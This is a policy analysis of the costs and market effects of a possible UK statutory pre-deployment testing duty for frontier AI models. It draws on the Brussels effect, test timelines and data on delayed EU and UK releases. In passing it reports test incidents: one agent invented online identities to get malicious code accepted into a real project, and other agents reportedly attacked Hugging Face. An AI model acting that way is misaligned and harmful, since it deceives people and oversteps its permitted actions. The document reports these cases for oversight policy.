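London also has banks and law firms whose choices other companies notice, so a supplier can cite them as reference customers when it sells to similar firms. Nobody has published an estimate of what these references are worth to an AI developer. The effect on international firms is easier to see. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and PwC is deploying it internally and building it into work for clients. Both have large British practices. Such a firm would have good reason to object if its London staff could not use the same model as its New York staff, and the developer could lose business well beyond Britain.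 About 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year account for 74% of Anthropic's revenue, so the opinion of a few large firms matters a good deal.

Britain is also cheap to serve because a product made for Americans needs no translation, so a developer would save little by leaving. The shared language also makes the British contribution harder to measure. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* sorts users by the main language of their messages, which groups Britons with everyone else who writes in English.

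If Google withheld a new Gemini model from the UK, it would risk more than chatbot sales. It can build Gemini into its search engine, office software, phones and browser, so those products might become worse there too. Google could keep an older model running in them, though, so a delay would cost it much less than a complete withdrawal.

### The Brussels effect

A country with a modest share of a company's sales can sometimes influence what the company does everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the best-known example the Brussels effect in 2012 and developed the idea in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). The European Union writes a rule for its own market, and companies follow it worldwide, though no treaty obliges them to, because that is cheaper than making one product for Europe and another for everyone else. Bradford argues that this happens when five conditions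 hold: a large market, the capacity to regulate it, strict standards, targets that cannot easily move, and products that are costly to vary by country.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied her account to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. They expected parts of the Act to change products outside Europe, most probably the systems that large American technology companies sell for uses the Act classes as high-risk. The EU market is several times the size of Britain's, so their conclusion does not apply directly to Britain, though the conditions it rests on do.

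Britain's weakest point is the size of its market. It has about 3% of users, compared with perhaps 20% for the EU, so a developer would regret losing it but could survive without it. Leaving would still mean giving up $1 billion a year, which is a lot to lose to avoid a cheap test.

**Regulatory capacity**, as Bradford uses the term, means both the expertise to write and apply rules and the legal power to punish companies that break them. AISI gives Britain an unusual amount of expertise, but Britain has almost none of the legal power. Parliament could grant that power fairly quickly, while expertise usually takes longer to build, so Britain is better placed on this condition than its lack of an AI law suggests.

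A company that sells one product everywhere has to meet the strictest rule it faces, so more lenient rules make no difference to it. A British duty that only required developers to hand over models would not set a safety standard. The Commons committee's scheme would come closer to setting one, because its regulator could forbid a launch. But stricter rules also make it more expensive to stay, so a country with a small market can't be as strict as one with a large market without driving developers away.

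One of Bradford's conditions is that a rule's targets cannot easily move. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can go elsewhere to escape a rule. A duty triggered by supply meets this condition fairly well, because it depends on where the customers are. But it is harder to tell where an AI service is supplied than where a car or a chemical is. A multinational bank could buy access through a foreign branch, or through an American cloud company whose computers are in another country. Parliament would have to say whether that counts as supply in the UK, and a loose definition would let the most valuable customers buy access without counting as part of the British market.

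Training a frontier model is so expensive that nobody would train a separate one for Britain. Siegmann and Anderljung observed that the cost of varying a product depends on how early in development the versions have to separate, and a rule about training data would force them to separate very early. A developer can easily vary the launch date, however, by keeping a finished model from British accounts while selling it to everyone else.

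### Complying in Britain and changing the product worldwide

Market leverage can therefore mean power over what a developer does in Britain or power over what it does everywhere. A little notation shows how they differ. Let B be the profit that a developer keeps by staying in the UK, and c the cost of the British test itself. Let D be the cost of treating Britain differently from other countries, for instance by launching later there, and W the cost of applying the British requirement in every country. The developer will stay if

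B > c + the smaller of D and W

and it will apply the requirement worldwide only if W is smaller than D.

The size of the market mainly affects B, and so whether the developer complies in Britain at all. It has much less influence on the choice between D and W. (It has some, because sales lost during a British delay are part of D, but with 3% of users Britain adds little.)

Suppose AISI finds a way round a model's safeguards and the developer is willing to fix them. Supplying the repaired model everywhere costs little, while keeping a faulty version for other countries would mean extra work and embarrassment. W is smaller than D, so the developer releases the repaired model worldwide, and users in countries such as Brazil also benefit from the British test. Now suppose the law requires a 30-day wait before launch. Applying that wait worldwide would delay the developer's newest product in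 markets that bring in well over 90% of its revenue. W is now much larger than D, so the developer launches on time elsewhere and a month later in Britain.

Britain could thus have enough leverage to make developers submit their models for testing, and a testing duty does not need a Brussels effect to work domestically. But a duty that relied on developers delaying their worldwide launches until AISI finished testing would need one, and a market of this size is unlikely to produce it.

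### Britain's dependence on foreign models

Barring a developer's model from sale would also hurt Britain, and ministers would know this when they decided whether to enforce the duty. British customers would feel the effect immediately, while the developer would lose perhaps 3% of its revenue. High British use makes the market worth more to developers, but it also makes a ban more painful for Britain.

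Britain has few domestic substitutes, as Smith pointed out, and even Google DeepMind's London researchers work for an American company. The rest of Europe offers limited help. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) found that European AI companies were six to twelve months behind the frontier and that Europe hosted only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Their report for the research institute RAND Europe, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, judged that Europe's main strategic levers gave it limited influence. It warned the EU and its members of a future choice between deep dependence on foreign systems and economic marginalisation. If they are right about the EU, Britain alone is unlikely to do better.

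Chinese open-weight models are a partial alternative. American hosting companies already offer Kimi K3, a large model that China's Moonshot AI released in July 2026. A model somewhat behind the best may be good enough for summarising documents or writing routine code, but it is a poor substitute for the newest model when a security team is defending a network against an attacker who has it. Some British institutions would also refuse to use a Chinese model.

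However, Britain depends on foreign suppliers as a group rather than on any one of them. A bank that lost access to Claude could move most of its work to GPT or Gemini. It would have to rewrite some software and recheck the results, but businesses already make such switches for commercial reasons. Ministers could therefore credibly threaten to bar a single developer that refused a test while its competitors complied. A threat to bar three or four at once would be much less credible, because Britain would lose access to the technology its government wants firms to adopt. But developers would find it hard to sustain a joint refusal, because any one that complied alone would have the British market to itself.

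## What a testing duty would cost a developer

Developers already pay for a good deal of outside testing, so only the added cost of a British duty counts against the value of their British sales. For a company that already works with AISI, the required test would probably add less than $20 million per model. But a developer that held back a new model worldwide for a month could lose hundreds of millions of dollars. It could avoid most of that loss by delaying only the British launch.

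### Staff, computing, secrets and lawsuits

Outside tests take up the time of staff who understand the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer's staff negotiate terms with the testers, set up secure access and supervise the test throughout. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what this costs per model, but OpenAI's British staff costs allow a rough one. They averaged £2.3 million per person in 2025, mostly in share awards, so twenty staff working on nothing else for a month would cost about £3.8 million, or $5 million.

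The tests also need computing power. In July 2026 AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheaper ones can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI's whole budget is about $80 million a year, based on figures from the Associated Press, and it pays for research as well as testing. If AISI spent all of it testing eight models a year and the law let it bill the developers, they would pay about $10 million per model.

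The risk of leaks depends on how much the testers can see. Under what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, testers can only put questions to the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access also shows them some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, which may let an outsider work out the model's size and design. White-box access lets them see nearly everything. A tester who works with several companies could also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

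Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, logging what testers do, giving testers accounts that expire and binding them to secrecy. Charnock and colleagues think such measures would probably be enough. They add that companies often submit to outside tests when no law requires it, so the benefits may outweigh the costs. That argument is weaker for a legal duty, because a company that volunteers can choose what to show testers and can stop.

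Bad test results could also expose a developer to legal action, because they would be dated evidence that it knew about a fault. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents. A plaintiff in a similar case would want any British test report. The tests themselves can also go wrong. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 122 test runs over four days in July 2026. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, invented online identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. The attempt failed and AISI found no real-world harm, but a statute would have to settle who pays for the damage if a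 similar attempt succeeds.

### How long a test takes

Developers sometimes publish how long outside testers had with a model before launch. The fullest list is *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which the blogger miclchen compiled with an AI model's help, checking only some of the entries. Many tests have no published duration, so the listed tests may not be typical. In the table below, CAISI is the American government's testing centre, and METR and SecureBio are independent testers.

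| Model and launch date | Tester | Published duration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

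Short tests can miss a lot. Charnock and colleagues say that in three weeks or less, testers can find obvious faults but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Apollo Research, an independent tester, declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations.

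American policy also allows about a month. Under President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the public launch usually comes after the partners get access, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. The scheme is voluntary, but the law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), still advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for it.

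A test delays a launch only if it runs past the date the developer had planned. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before release, so its three-week test fitted into OpenAI's schedule. Apollo had less time with Claude Opus 4.6. It received its first version on 24 January 2026, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. If AISI had started a 20-business-day test on 26 January, the next working day after Apollo received the model, it would have finished on 20 February, about two weeks after the launch. To avoid the delay, Anthropic would have needed a version fit for testing by 8 January. But a model tested that early may change so much during the test that the results no longer describe what customers get.

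### What developers already do

In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI was already receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before launch. If a duty required the same access from these three over the same few days, it would add almost no cost. It would cost them more if AISI wanted a month or deeper access. A developer with no such arrangement would have to set one up.

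A British testing duty would add less cost where other countries' laws require the same work. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out most of the duties below. The American dates come from Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

| Law | Outside testing or audit | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Overlap with a UK test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act accepts internal evaluation; the code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Large |
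| California's frontier AI act, in force since January 2026 | None, but the developer must disclose whether it used outsiders | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Small |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | None, with a similar disclosure rule | 72 hours | Small |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audit every year from 2028 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Partial |

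The EU Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from intruders. Developers who sign its voluntary code of practice promise more detailed measures, and must bring in outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already known to be safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has also had the power to demand information, examine models and order recalls, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Passing The Buck*. A developer preparing for an outside test under the code could give AISI the same version of the model through the same secure system, so a British test at the same time would add little work.

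The state laws do less to lower the cost. California and New York make large developers publish a safety framework, which explains how the company finds and limits severe risks. A developer could reuse that paperwork in Britain, but it would not have an outside test to reuse. Illinois's auditors will check each year whether a developer complies with the law, but they could do part of that from records without running the model, and the audit may not coincide with a launch.

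California may go further. In November 2026 a panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It also recommended that developers report critical incidents within 48 hours. If legislators adopt these recommendations, several of the companies that a British duty would cover will have to pay for outside tests at home.

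Companies have fought compulsory testing harder than the staff time it takes would explain. CSIS reports that New York's legislators removed an outside-evaluation requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and that California's added one to their bill in July 2025 and then removed it. Companies also objected to the requirement in the EU code. Yet some of the same companies invite outsiders to test their models. They seem to value control over the terms, including the option to launch on schedule if a test overruns.

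### Four ways to respond

A developer subject to a British testing duty could complete the test before its planned launch. If the test takes longer, the developer could delay the launch worldwide, launch later in Britain than elsewhere, or keep the model out of Britain.

An example, in which every figure is an assumption, shows how far apart the costs are. A developer earns $60 billion a year, between the current rates of OpenAI and Anthropic. A new model adds 10% to that revenue, or $500 million a month. Britain supplies 4% of sales, within the range estimated earlier. The test delays the launch by one month, and the model stays current for six months before a successor replaces it on schedule.

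| Choice | Calculation | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Test before the planned launch | No delay | $0 |
| Delay worldwide | $500m × 1 month | $500m |
| Delay in the UK only | 4% × $500m × 1 month | $20m |
| Stay out of the UK | 4% × $500m × 6 months | $120m |

The developer also pays for the test unless it stays out, so staggering beats staying out as long as the test costs less than $100 million. The test would cost roughly $15 million based on the estimates above, with $5 million for staff and $10 million for AISI's bill.

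"Staying out" means withholding one new model while still selling the older ones. If the developer withdrew all its models from Britain, it would lose 4% of its total revenue, or $1.2 billion in six months. The figures are for revenue, so the developer would lose less profit than they show. Some customers who have to wait will also buy later.

The earlier condition for staying in Britain was B > c + the smaller of D and W. For this one model, the benefit of staying (B) is $120 million, the cost of treating Britain differently (D) is $20 million, and the cost of applying the delay everywhere (W) is $500 million. Let s be Britain's share of sales, m the extra revenue per month worldwide, L the model's life in months and t the delay in months. Because D is smaller than W, the developer will prefer a late launch to none if

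c < s × m × (L − t)

The developer is willing to pay more for the test when the share is larger or the model's life is longer, and less when the delay is longer.

### When the order changes

The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row. If the test costs more than the figure in the final column, staying out of the UK is cheaper than launching there late.

| Assumptions | Delay worldwide | Delay in the UK only | Stay out | Break-even test cost |
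|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $500m | $20m | $120m | $100m |
| UK share of 1.5% | $500m | $7.5m | $45m | $37.5m |
| UK share of 6% | $500m | $30m | $180m | $150m |
| One-week delay | $115m | $5m | $120m | $115m |
| Three-month delay | $1,500m | $60m | $120m | $60m |
| Three-month model life | $500m | $20m | $60m | $40m |
| Three-month delay and three-month life | $1,500m | $60m | $60m | $0 |

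Britain's share of sales has a limited effect on the choice between launching late and staying out, because a smaller share reduces the cost of both in the same proportion. With the other assumptions unchanged, a $15 million test would make staying out cheaper only if Britain supplied less than 0.6% of sales.

The model's life matters more, and it may be shorter than six months. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 ten weeks after Opus 4.5. With a ten-week life, a one-month delay and a 4% share, the break-even test cost falls to about $26 million. If the share is also cut to 1.5%, it falls to about $10 million, and a $15 million test becomes a reason to skip Britain. On these terms, a developer might well not release a minor update in Britain.

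A developer would find it harder to skip several models in a row. Suppose it withheld three successive models from Britain, each adding another $500 million a month worldwide. It would lose $120 million in the first six months, $240 million in the next six and $360 million in the last six, as British customers fell further behind. That adds up to $720 million over 18 months, whereas launching all three models a month late would cost $60 million in total. The loss from withholding them would be larger if British customers stopped paying for the old model and switched to a rival's newer one.

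Very short tests also change how the options rank by cost. A worldwide delay of less than about a week costs less than staying out of Britain, and AISI's published tests took between three working days and eight days. A one-day worldwide delay would lose the developer about $17 million, which is about $16 million more than a one-day delay in Britain alone. But launching separately in Britain also means extra work and complaints from multinational clients. If those cost more than $16 million, delaying the launch everywhere for a day would be cheaper.

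American developers have fought over test length for the same reason. A draft of the June order allowed the government 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In the example, the difference is worth about $1.25 billion in worldwide sales. No developer would delay a worldwide launch by 90 days for the sake of British customers. It would launch in Britain three months late, so a slow British test is much more likely to delay a model's release there than to prevent it. Developers become more likely to skip Britain than to launch late only when the wait takes up most of the model's useful life.

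### What the sum leaves out

A developer may fear the precedent more than the test. If it accepts a month's delay in Britain, other governments may ask for the same, and if all of them did, the developer would lose another $480 million per model. Staying out of Britain to discourage imitators would cost $100 million more than launching late there, before counting the cost of the test, so it would pay only if it cut the chance of worldwide imitation by more than about 20 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from giving up 4% of sales, especially as the EU and several American states have already passed their own laws.

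Open-ended powers to block a release are a more serious worry. The MPs proposed them because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out, voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when a public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's. But a power to block only the British launch of a new model adds less to a developer's costs than developers might think. A developer whose model is refused loses $120 million in British sales plus the cost of the test, but it would lose the same $120 million if it never applied.

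The fear that developers would leave therefore depends on wider effects. Customers abroad might avoid a model that Britain had banned. The committee's regulator could also halt high-risk training in a London laboratory, or suspend a service already on sale, putting the developer's existing British revenue at risk.

Washington has already used a much stronger power. US government action made two leading American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. He appears to mean the 12 June export directive that, according to CSIS, barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. In the example, an 18-day worldwide stoppage of the new model would cost about $300 million, but Britain could not impose one on a company based in California.

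The possible loss of secrets is the hardest cost to estimate. If a test carried a 1% chance of a leak that would cost the developer $10 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million, enough to cancel the whole advantage of launching late in Britain over not launching there at all. The probability and cost of the leak are invented, and nobody has good estimates of either, but the example shows why a developer might resist white-box access while accepting black-box tests without complaint.

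### How the design of the duty changes the cost

Ministers could limit the delay by setting a deadline, after which the developer may launch whether or not AISI has finished. Two weeks would be long enough for all but one of the tests listed earlier, and a developer could usually fit that into its schedule. A limit of 20 business days would give AISI time for better tests. It would add little delay for a company that already allows that long for testing under the EU code, provided AISI's tests ran at the same time. Parliament could also let AISI test after launch, which would remove the delay, but that would be too late for open-weight models.

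If Britain accepted foreign test results, developers would spend less on staff and computing and would show their secrets to fewer outsiders. In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) suggested that AISI and the EU's AI Office recognise each other's results and agree who evaluates which systems. But they would keep the two bodies' work separate where it needs sensitive information or deep access to a model, and pre-release tests often need both. American results would also be difficult to use, because the June order sets up a classified process for measuring a model's cyber abilities and AISI can't rely on results it isn't allowed to read.

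A narrower duty would require fewer tests. The EU's heavier duties start at 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of the computing used in training. California and New York set a threshold ten times higher and cover only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that three models exceed the American threshold and about 15 more fall between it and the EU's. A British duty with the American limits would exempt almost every start-up.

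The law would also have to define what counts as a new model. If every update needed a test, a developer that released updates monthly could spend most of the year waiting. An exemption for models similar to one that had already passed, like the exemption in the EU code, would prevent that. eWeek raises the question of whether AISI would test only the base model or also the agents that companies build from it and equip with tools and passwords. Testing the agents would reveal more, but it would increase the work each time a developer added a tool.

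Whatever the duty covers, a developer may be unable to comply. When AISI lost access to new American models in autumn 2026, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold them back until an American review was complete, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. If British law had forbidden any launch without an AISI test, British customers would have had to wait for the American review as well as the AISI test. A time limit that ran from the day AISI received the model would not have helped, because AISI did not have the models. The law would need an exception for developers whose own government forbids the test, perhaps with testing after launch as a substitute.

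## Delayed and withheld model launches in the EU and the UK

Frontier developers have launched some models late in Britain and withheld others altogether. Regulation was probably the main reason in most of these cases, chiefly data protection law, which limits how companies may use personal data, including to train models. These cases are good evidence that a law can affect where developers launch models, but much weaker evidence that a testing duty would have the same effect.

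### The study of 375 releases

The figures Smith cited, 7% for Britain and 11% for the EU, match those in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI). GovAI's researchers collected 375 releases of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They checked whether each release reached the EU and the UK later than the US, or never, then looked in public sources for the most likely reason.

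| Finding | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases late or missing | 11%, or about 41 | 7%, or about 26 |
| Meta's releases late or missing | About 26% | About 15% |
| Wait for the top-ranked model | 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app; none for software developers | None |
| Public releases late or missing, January to May 2026 | None | None |

GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases in total, which is almost exactly the sum of the EU and UK cases, so it probably counted a model twice if it was late in both places. The cases may involve little more than 40 different models.

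The researchers judged regulation to be the main cause, though not necessarily the only one, in 56 of the 68 cases. They attributed nine to something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready, and the remaining three have no stated main cause. GovAI's summary doesn't divide the 56 between the EU and the UK, but even if all 12 of the other cases were British, regulation would still be the main cause in 14 of Britain's 26 or so. On these judgements, regulation delayed or prevented between 4% and 7% of releases in Britain.

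GovAI calls the judgements tentative, and the report has not gone through formal peer review. Public sources often repeat what the companies said, and a company may blame regulators when its product isn't ready or when it wants a law changed. It may also keep quiet about a legal doubt to avoid an investigation, so the judgements could overstate or understate regulation's role. For regulation's share to fall to half of all cases, 22 of the 56 judgements would have to be wrong, which is a lot but not impossible when the evidence is mostly press statements.

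Some of the coverage went further than the study. Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, attributed the whole 11% to EU data protection rules, although the researchers had found other causes too. In the same article John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, concluded more modestly that policymakers should consider delays to model access "as a factor" when they design AI rules.

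### What the percentages hide

The 7% figure counts a minor update the same as a flagship model, and it doesn't measure how long customers waited. GovAI's summary gives the length of only one delay, the 71-day one.

The finding about top-ranked models is more useful to someone defending a network. GovAI ranked models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and found that British companies could always buy the top-ranked general-purpose model on public sale as soon as American companies could. However, the model with the highest overall score isn't always the best at a particular job.

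Meta's late and missing releases raise the averages. If Meta made a quarter of all the releases, which is only an assumption, about 6% of the other three companies' releases were late or missing in the EU and about 4% in Britain. Meta planned to train on its users' Facebook and Instagram posts, so data protection law affected it more directly than the others. It also let anyone download its Llama models for free, so it lost little direct revenue when it kept one out of a country. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for their models, so they would lose more by doing the same.

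Delays have become rarer over time. GovAI suggests this is because the companies have grown from research groups into commercial businesses with proper legal departments, and because regulators have clarified how data protection law applies to these models. Both explanations are plausible. But the absence of delays in early 2026 is fairly weak evidence of improvement in Britain. The dataset averages about four releases a month, or 20 in five months. If each still had a 7% chance of arriving late, there would be a 23% chance of seeing no delays at all. With 40 releases, the chance would be about 5%. For the EU, where the rate is 11%, the chance would be 10% with 20 releases and 1% with 40. Delays also tend to cluster, because one legal dispute can hold up several models, so the chance of seeing none is higher than these figures.

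The clean record also leaves out trusted-access releases, of which there were several in the same five months, including GPT-5.5-Cyber and Claude Mythos. Tolomia (2026) reports in *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model* that OpenAI said on 11 May it would give the EU access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, while Anthropic had not yet made a similar offer for Mythos. GovAI thinks American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

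Companies outside the study may behave differently. The four companies it covers do not include Microsoft, xAI, the Chinese developers or any start-up. Xataka On's *The EU Won't Receive Meta’s Next Major AI Models* mentioned that Microsoft's Copilot+ for Windows 11 was still not officially available in Europe. A start-up with few European customers might skip a market far more readily than Google would. The study records only where models went on sale, so it does not cover relocation or diverted investment.

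### Meta's image models and chatbot

In July 2024 Meta said it would release a multimodal version of Llama, which handles images, sound and video as well as text, but not in the EU. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reported that Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta still planned to release the model in Britain.

British and EU data protection law were almost the same, because Britain kept its own version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) after Brexit. Under both, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. Meta wanted to train AI on its users' public posts and relied on "legitimate interest", which can allow a company to use data without asking for consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned.

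According to Arnal's *AI at Risk in the EU*, Britain quickly decided that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, while the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national regulators, took months to issue an opinion. A Meta representative complained to Axios that European regulators "take much longer to interpret existing laws" than those elsewhere, Xataka On reports. Arnal concludes that the EU's implementation of the GDPR, rather than the regulation itself, is holding back innovation.

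This is the closest thing in the record to a controlled experiment. Meta had the same models and faced nearly the same law in both places, but it could get an answer sooner in Britain. This suggests that developers can accept a legal obligation once they know what it requires. The comparison is imperfect because Meta also wanted the EU to change its approach, and withholding its newest models was one way to pressure regulators.

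Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, reached the EU late because the Irish Data Protection Commission halted its European launch over Meta's plan to train on Facebook and Instagram users' data. Meta launched it in 41 European countries in March 2025, about a year late and with text only, according to *Meta AI expands to Europe after regulatory delays*, an unsigned article. Meta said the launch had "taken longer than we would have liked".

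Meta wanted to launch Meta AI but a regulator stopped it, so the evidence that regulation caused the delay doesn't depend on Meta's word. Meta itself chose to withhold the multimodal Llama models, which makes them the better example for the flight-risk objection, since that objection is about companies that choose to leave. Meta AI is closer to an example of persistence, because Meta still entered the market after waiting a year and accepting a reduced product. A count of late launches doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

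### The Claude 3 Opus web app

Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, but people in the EU could not use it on Anthropic's website until 14 May. Software developers there had access from the first day through the API, the interface that lets other programs use a model. The Decoder reported that until May the only other way to use it was through a VPN, which can disguise a user's location. Britain got access through the website at the same time as the United States.

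When Anthropic opened its web app to the EU, it made an Irish subsidiary responsible for the personal data of users in Europe, including Britain, and changed how long it kept data. These changes suggest that data protection law contributed to the delay, though Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to launch elsewhere first.

Claude 3 Opus was on sale in the EU through the API throughout the 71 days that the web app was delayed. The delay therefore had to do with running a chatbot for the public, not with the model itself. A testing duty would apply to the model, so a company that hadn't completed the test would probably have to hold back the API as well. That would be worse for businesses than the Claude 3 Opus delay was.

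### Features that stay out of Europe

When AI features are missing, people often blame regulation with little evidence. MSPoweruser's *ChatGPT's Deep Search is yet to come to Europe* attributed the absence of an OpenAI research tool to "regulatory delays", but that was the site's own explanation.

FoxxeLabs' *Google Excludes EEA from Personal Intelligence* blames the EU AI Act for a more recent case. It reports that on 14 April 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence worldwide except in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the UK. The Act can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't apply in Britain or Switzerland. Data protection law is a better explanation, since all the excluded countries have similar versions of it and a service that personalises answers has to use personal data.

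If that report is right, Britain can receive every new model and still miss products that companies build on them, because Google's launch fell within the five months in which GovAI found no late or missing models. Google also appears to have treated Europe as one region, so some of Britain's 26 or so cases may have occurred because a company was worried about the EU and excluded Britain along with it.

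Apple's dispute with the EU is mainly about competition law. In September 2026 it launched Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, but not on phones, tablets or watches in the EU. Siri AI did launch in Britain, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. Apple didn't give its exact reasons for withholding it in the EU. Ben Wood, an analyst at CCS Insight, told ITPro that Apple's approach conflicted with EU rules because parts of its platforms are completely closed to outsiders.

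That sounds like a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest technology platforms open their systems to competitors. The list of affected devices also suggests this, because it leaves out Macs. The Digital Markets Act covers the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not the Mac's, whereas a rule about AI models would apply to all three. ITPro also mentions the AI Act's new transparency rules, which may have played some part. A testing duty would not require Apple to open its phones to rivals, so this case is weak evidence of how a frontier developer would respond to one.

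### Launches since the AI Act became enforceable

The AI Act is the closest European equivalent to a testing duty, but its rules for general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, so they cover just the last ten months of GovAI's eight-year dataset. The researchers found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed or kept out a model in that time, but the European Commission could not yet punish anyone for breaking those rules. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers warned enforcement might create barriers later.

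The Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to fine, took effect on 2 August 2026. Since then, no frontier developer appears to have publicly blamed the Act for a delayed or withheld model. But nobody seems to have extended GovAI's count past May, so a less prominent case could have gone unnoticed.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first major test of the new powers to attract much comment. It launched on 3 September, a month after the powers took effect. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that business customers on the company's cyber security platform got access first, followed by all paying customers, and mentions no restriction by country. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026) claims that the model "didn't reach Europe at all", but bases this on OpenAI offering no option to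 keep data in Europe at launch.

A bank or hospital that must store its data in the EU might not be able to use Astra without an EU storage option, while an ordinary subscriber could. For such customers the launch was late because of where OpenAI's computers store data. Astra's longer delay was worldwide and had nothing to do with Europe. OpenAI held the model back for several weeks while it rebuilt safety tools after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

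Companies have also had little enforcement to react to. In late August the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. It was still reviewing their replies in October and had not named the companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Such a request doesn't mean a company has broken the rules. Models on sale before August 2025 also have extra time to comply. A company willing to answer questions might still withhold its next model after a large fine.

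So far, some developers may have chosen to launch models before finishing the required paperwork. The Act requires a public summary of the content used to train each model. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models without one, though its sister model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had a summary. The lab concedes that OpenAI might not owe a separate summary if Sol is built on Luna. Where a summary was due, the developer seems to have preferred risking a penalty to delaying the launch.

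A count of delays leaves out cases where a developer launches a model on time and publishes a missing document afterwards. Those cases matter for the design of a British duty. The developer loses only goodwill by publishing late. If the law forbids a launch before the test, the developer can't postpone the test in the same way, so it is more likely to launch late.

### From data protection to testing

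Predicting the effect of a testing duty from this record assumes that developers would treat a test much as they treated data protection law, but the two create different problems. Under the GDPR, Meta could not be sure that it was allowed to train on its users' posts at all, and it had no date by which to expect an answer. If a regulator decided against a developer after training, the developer might have to retrain the model or pay a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

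A test doesn't raise questions about the training data. The developer gives AISI access to a finished or nearly finished model, and the test ends after a fixed period if the law sets one. AISI's published tests of Claude models took at most eight days, whereas the Claude 3 Opus web app was delayed by 71 days and Meta AI by about a year. A developer can also schedule a test to run while it prepares the launch, but it can't schedule when a regulator will settle a legal question.

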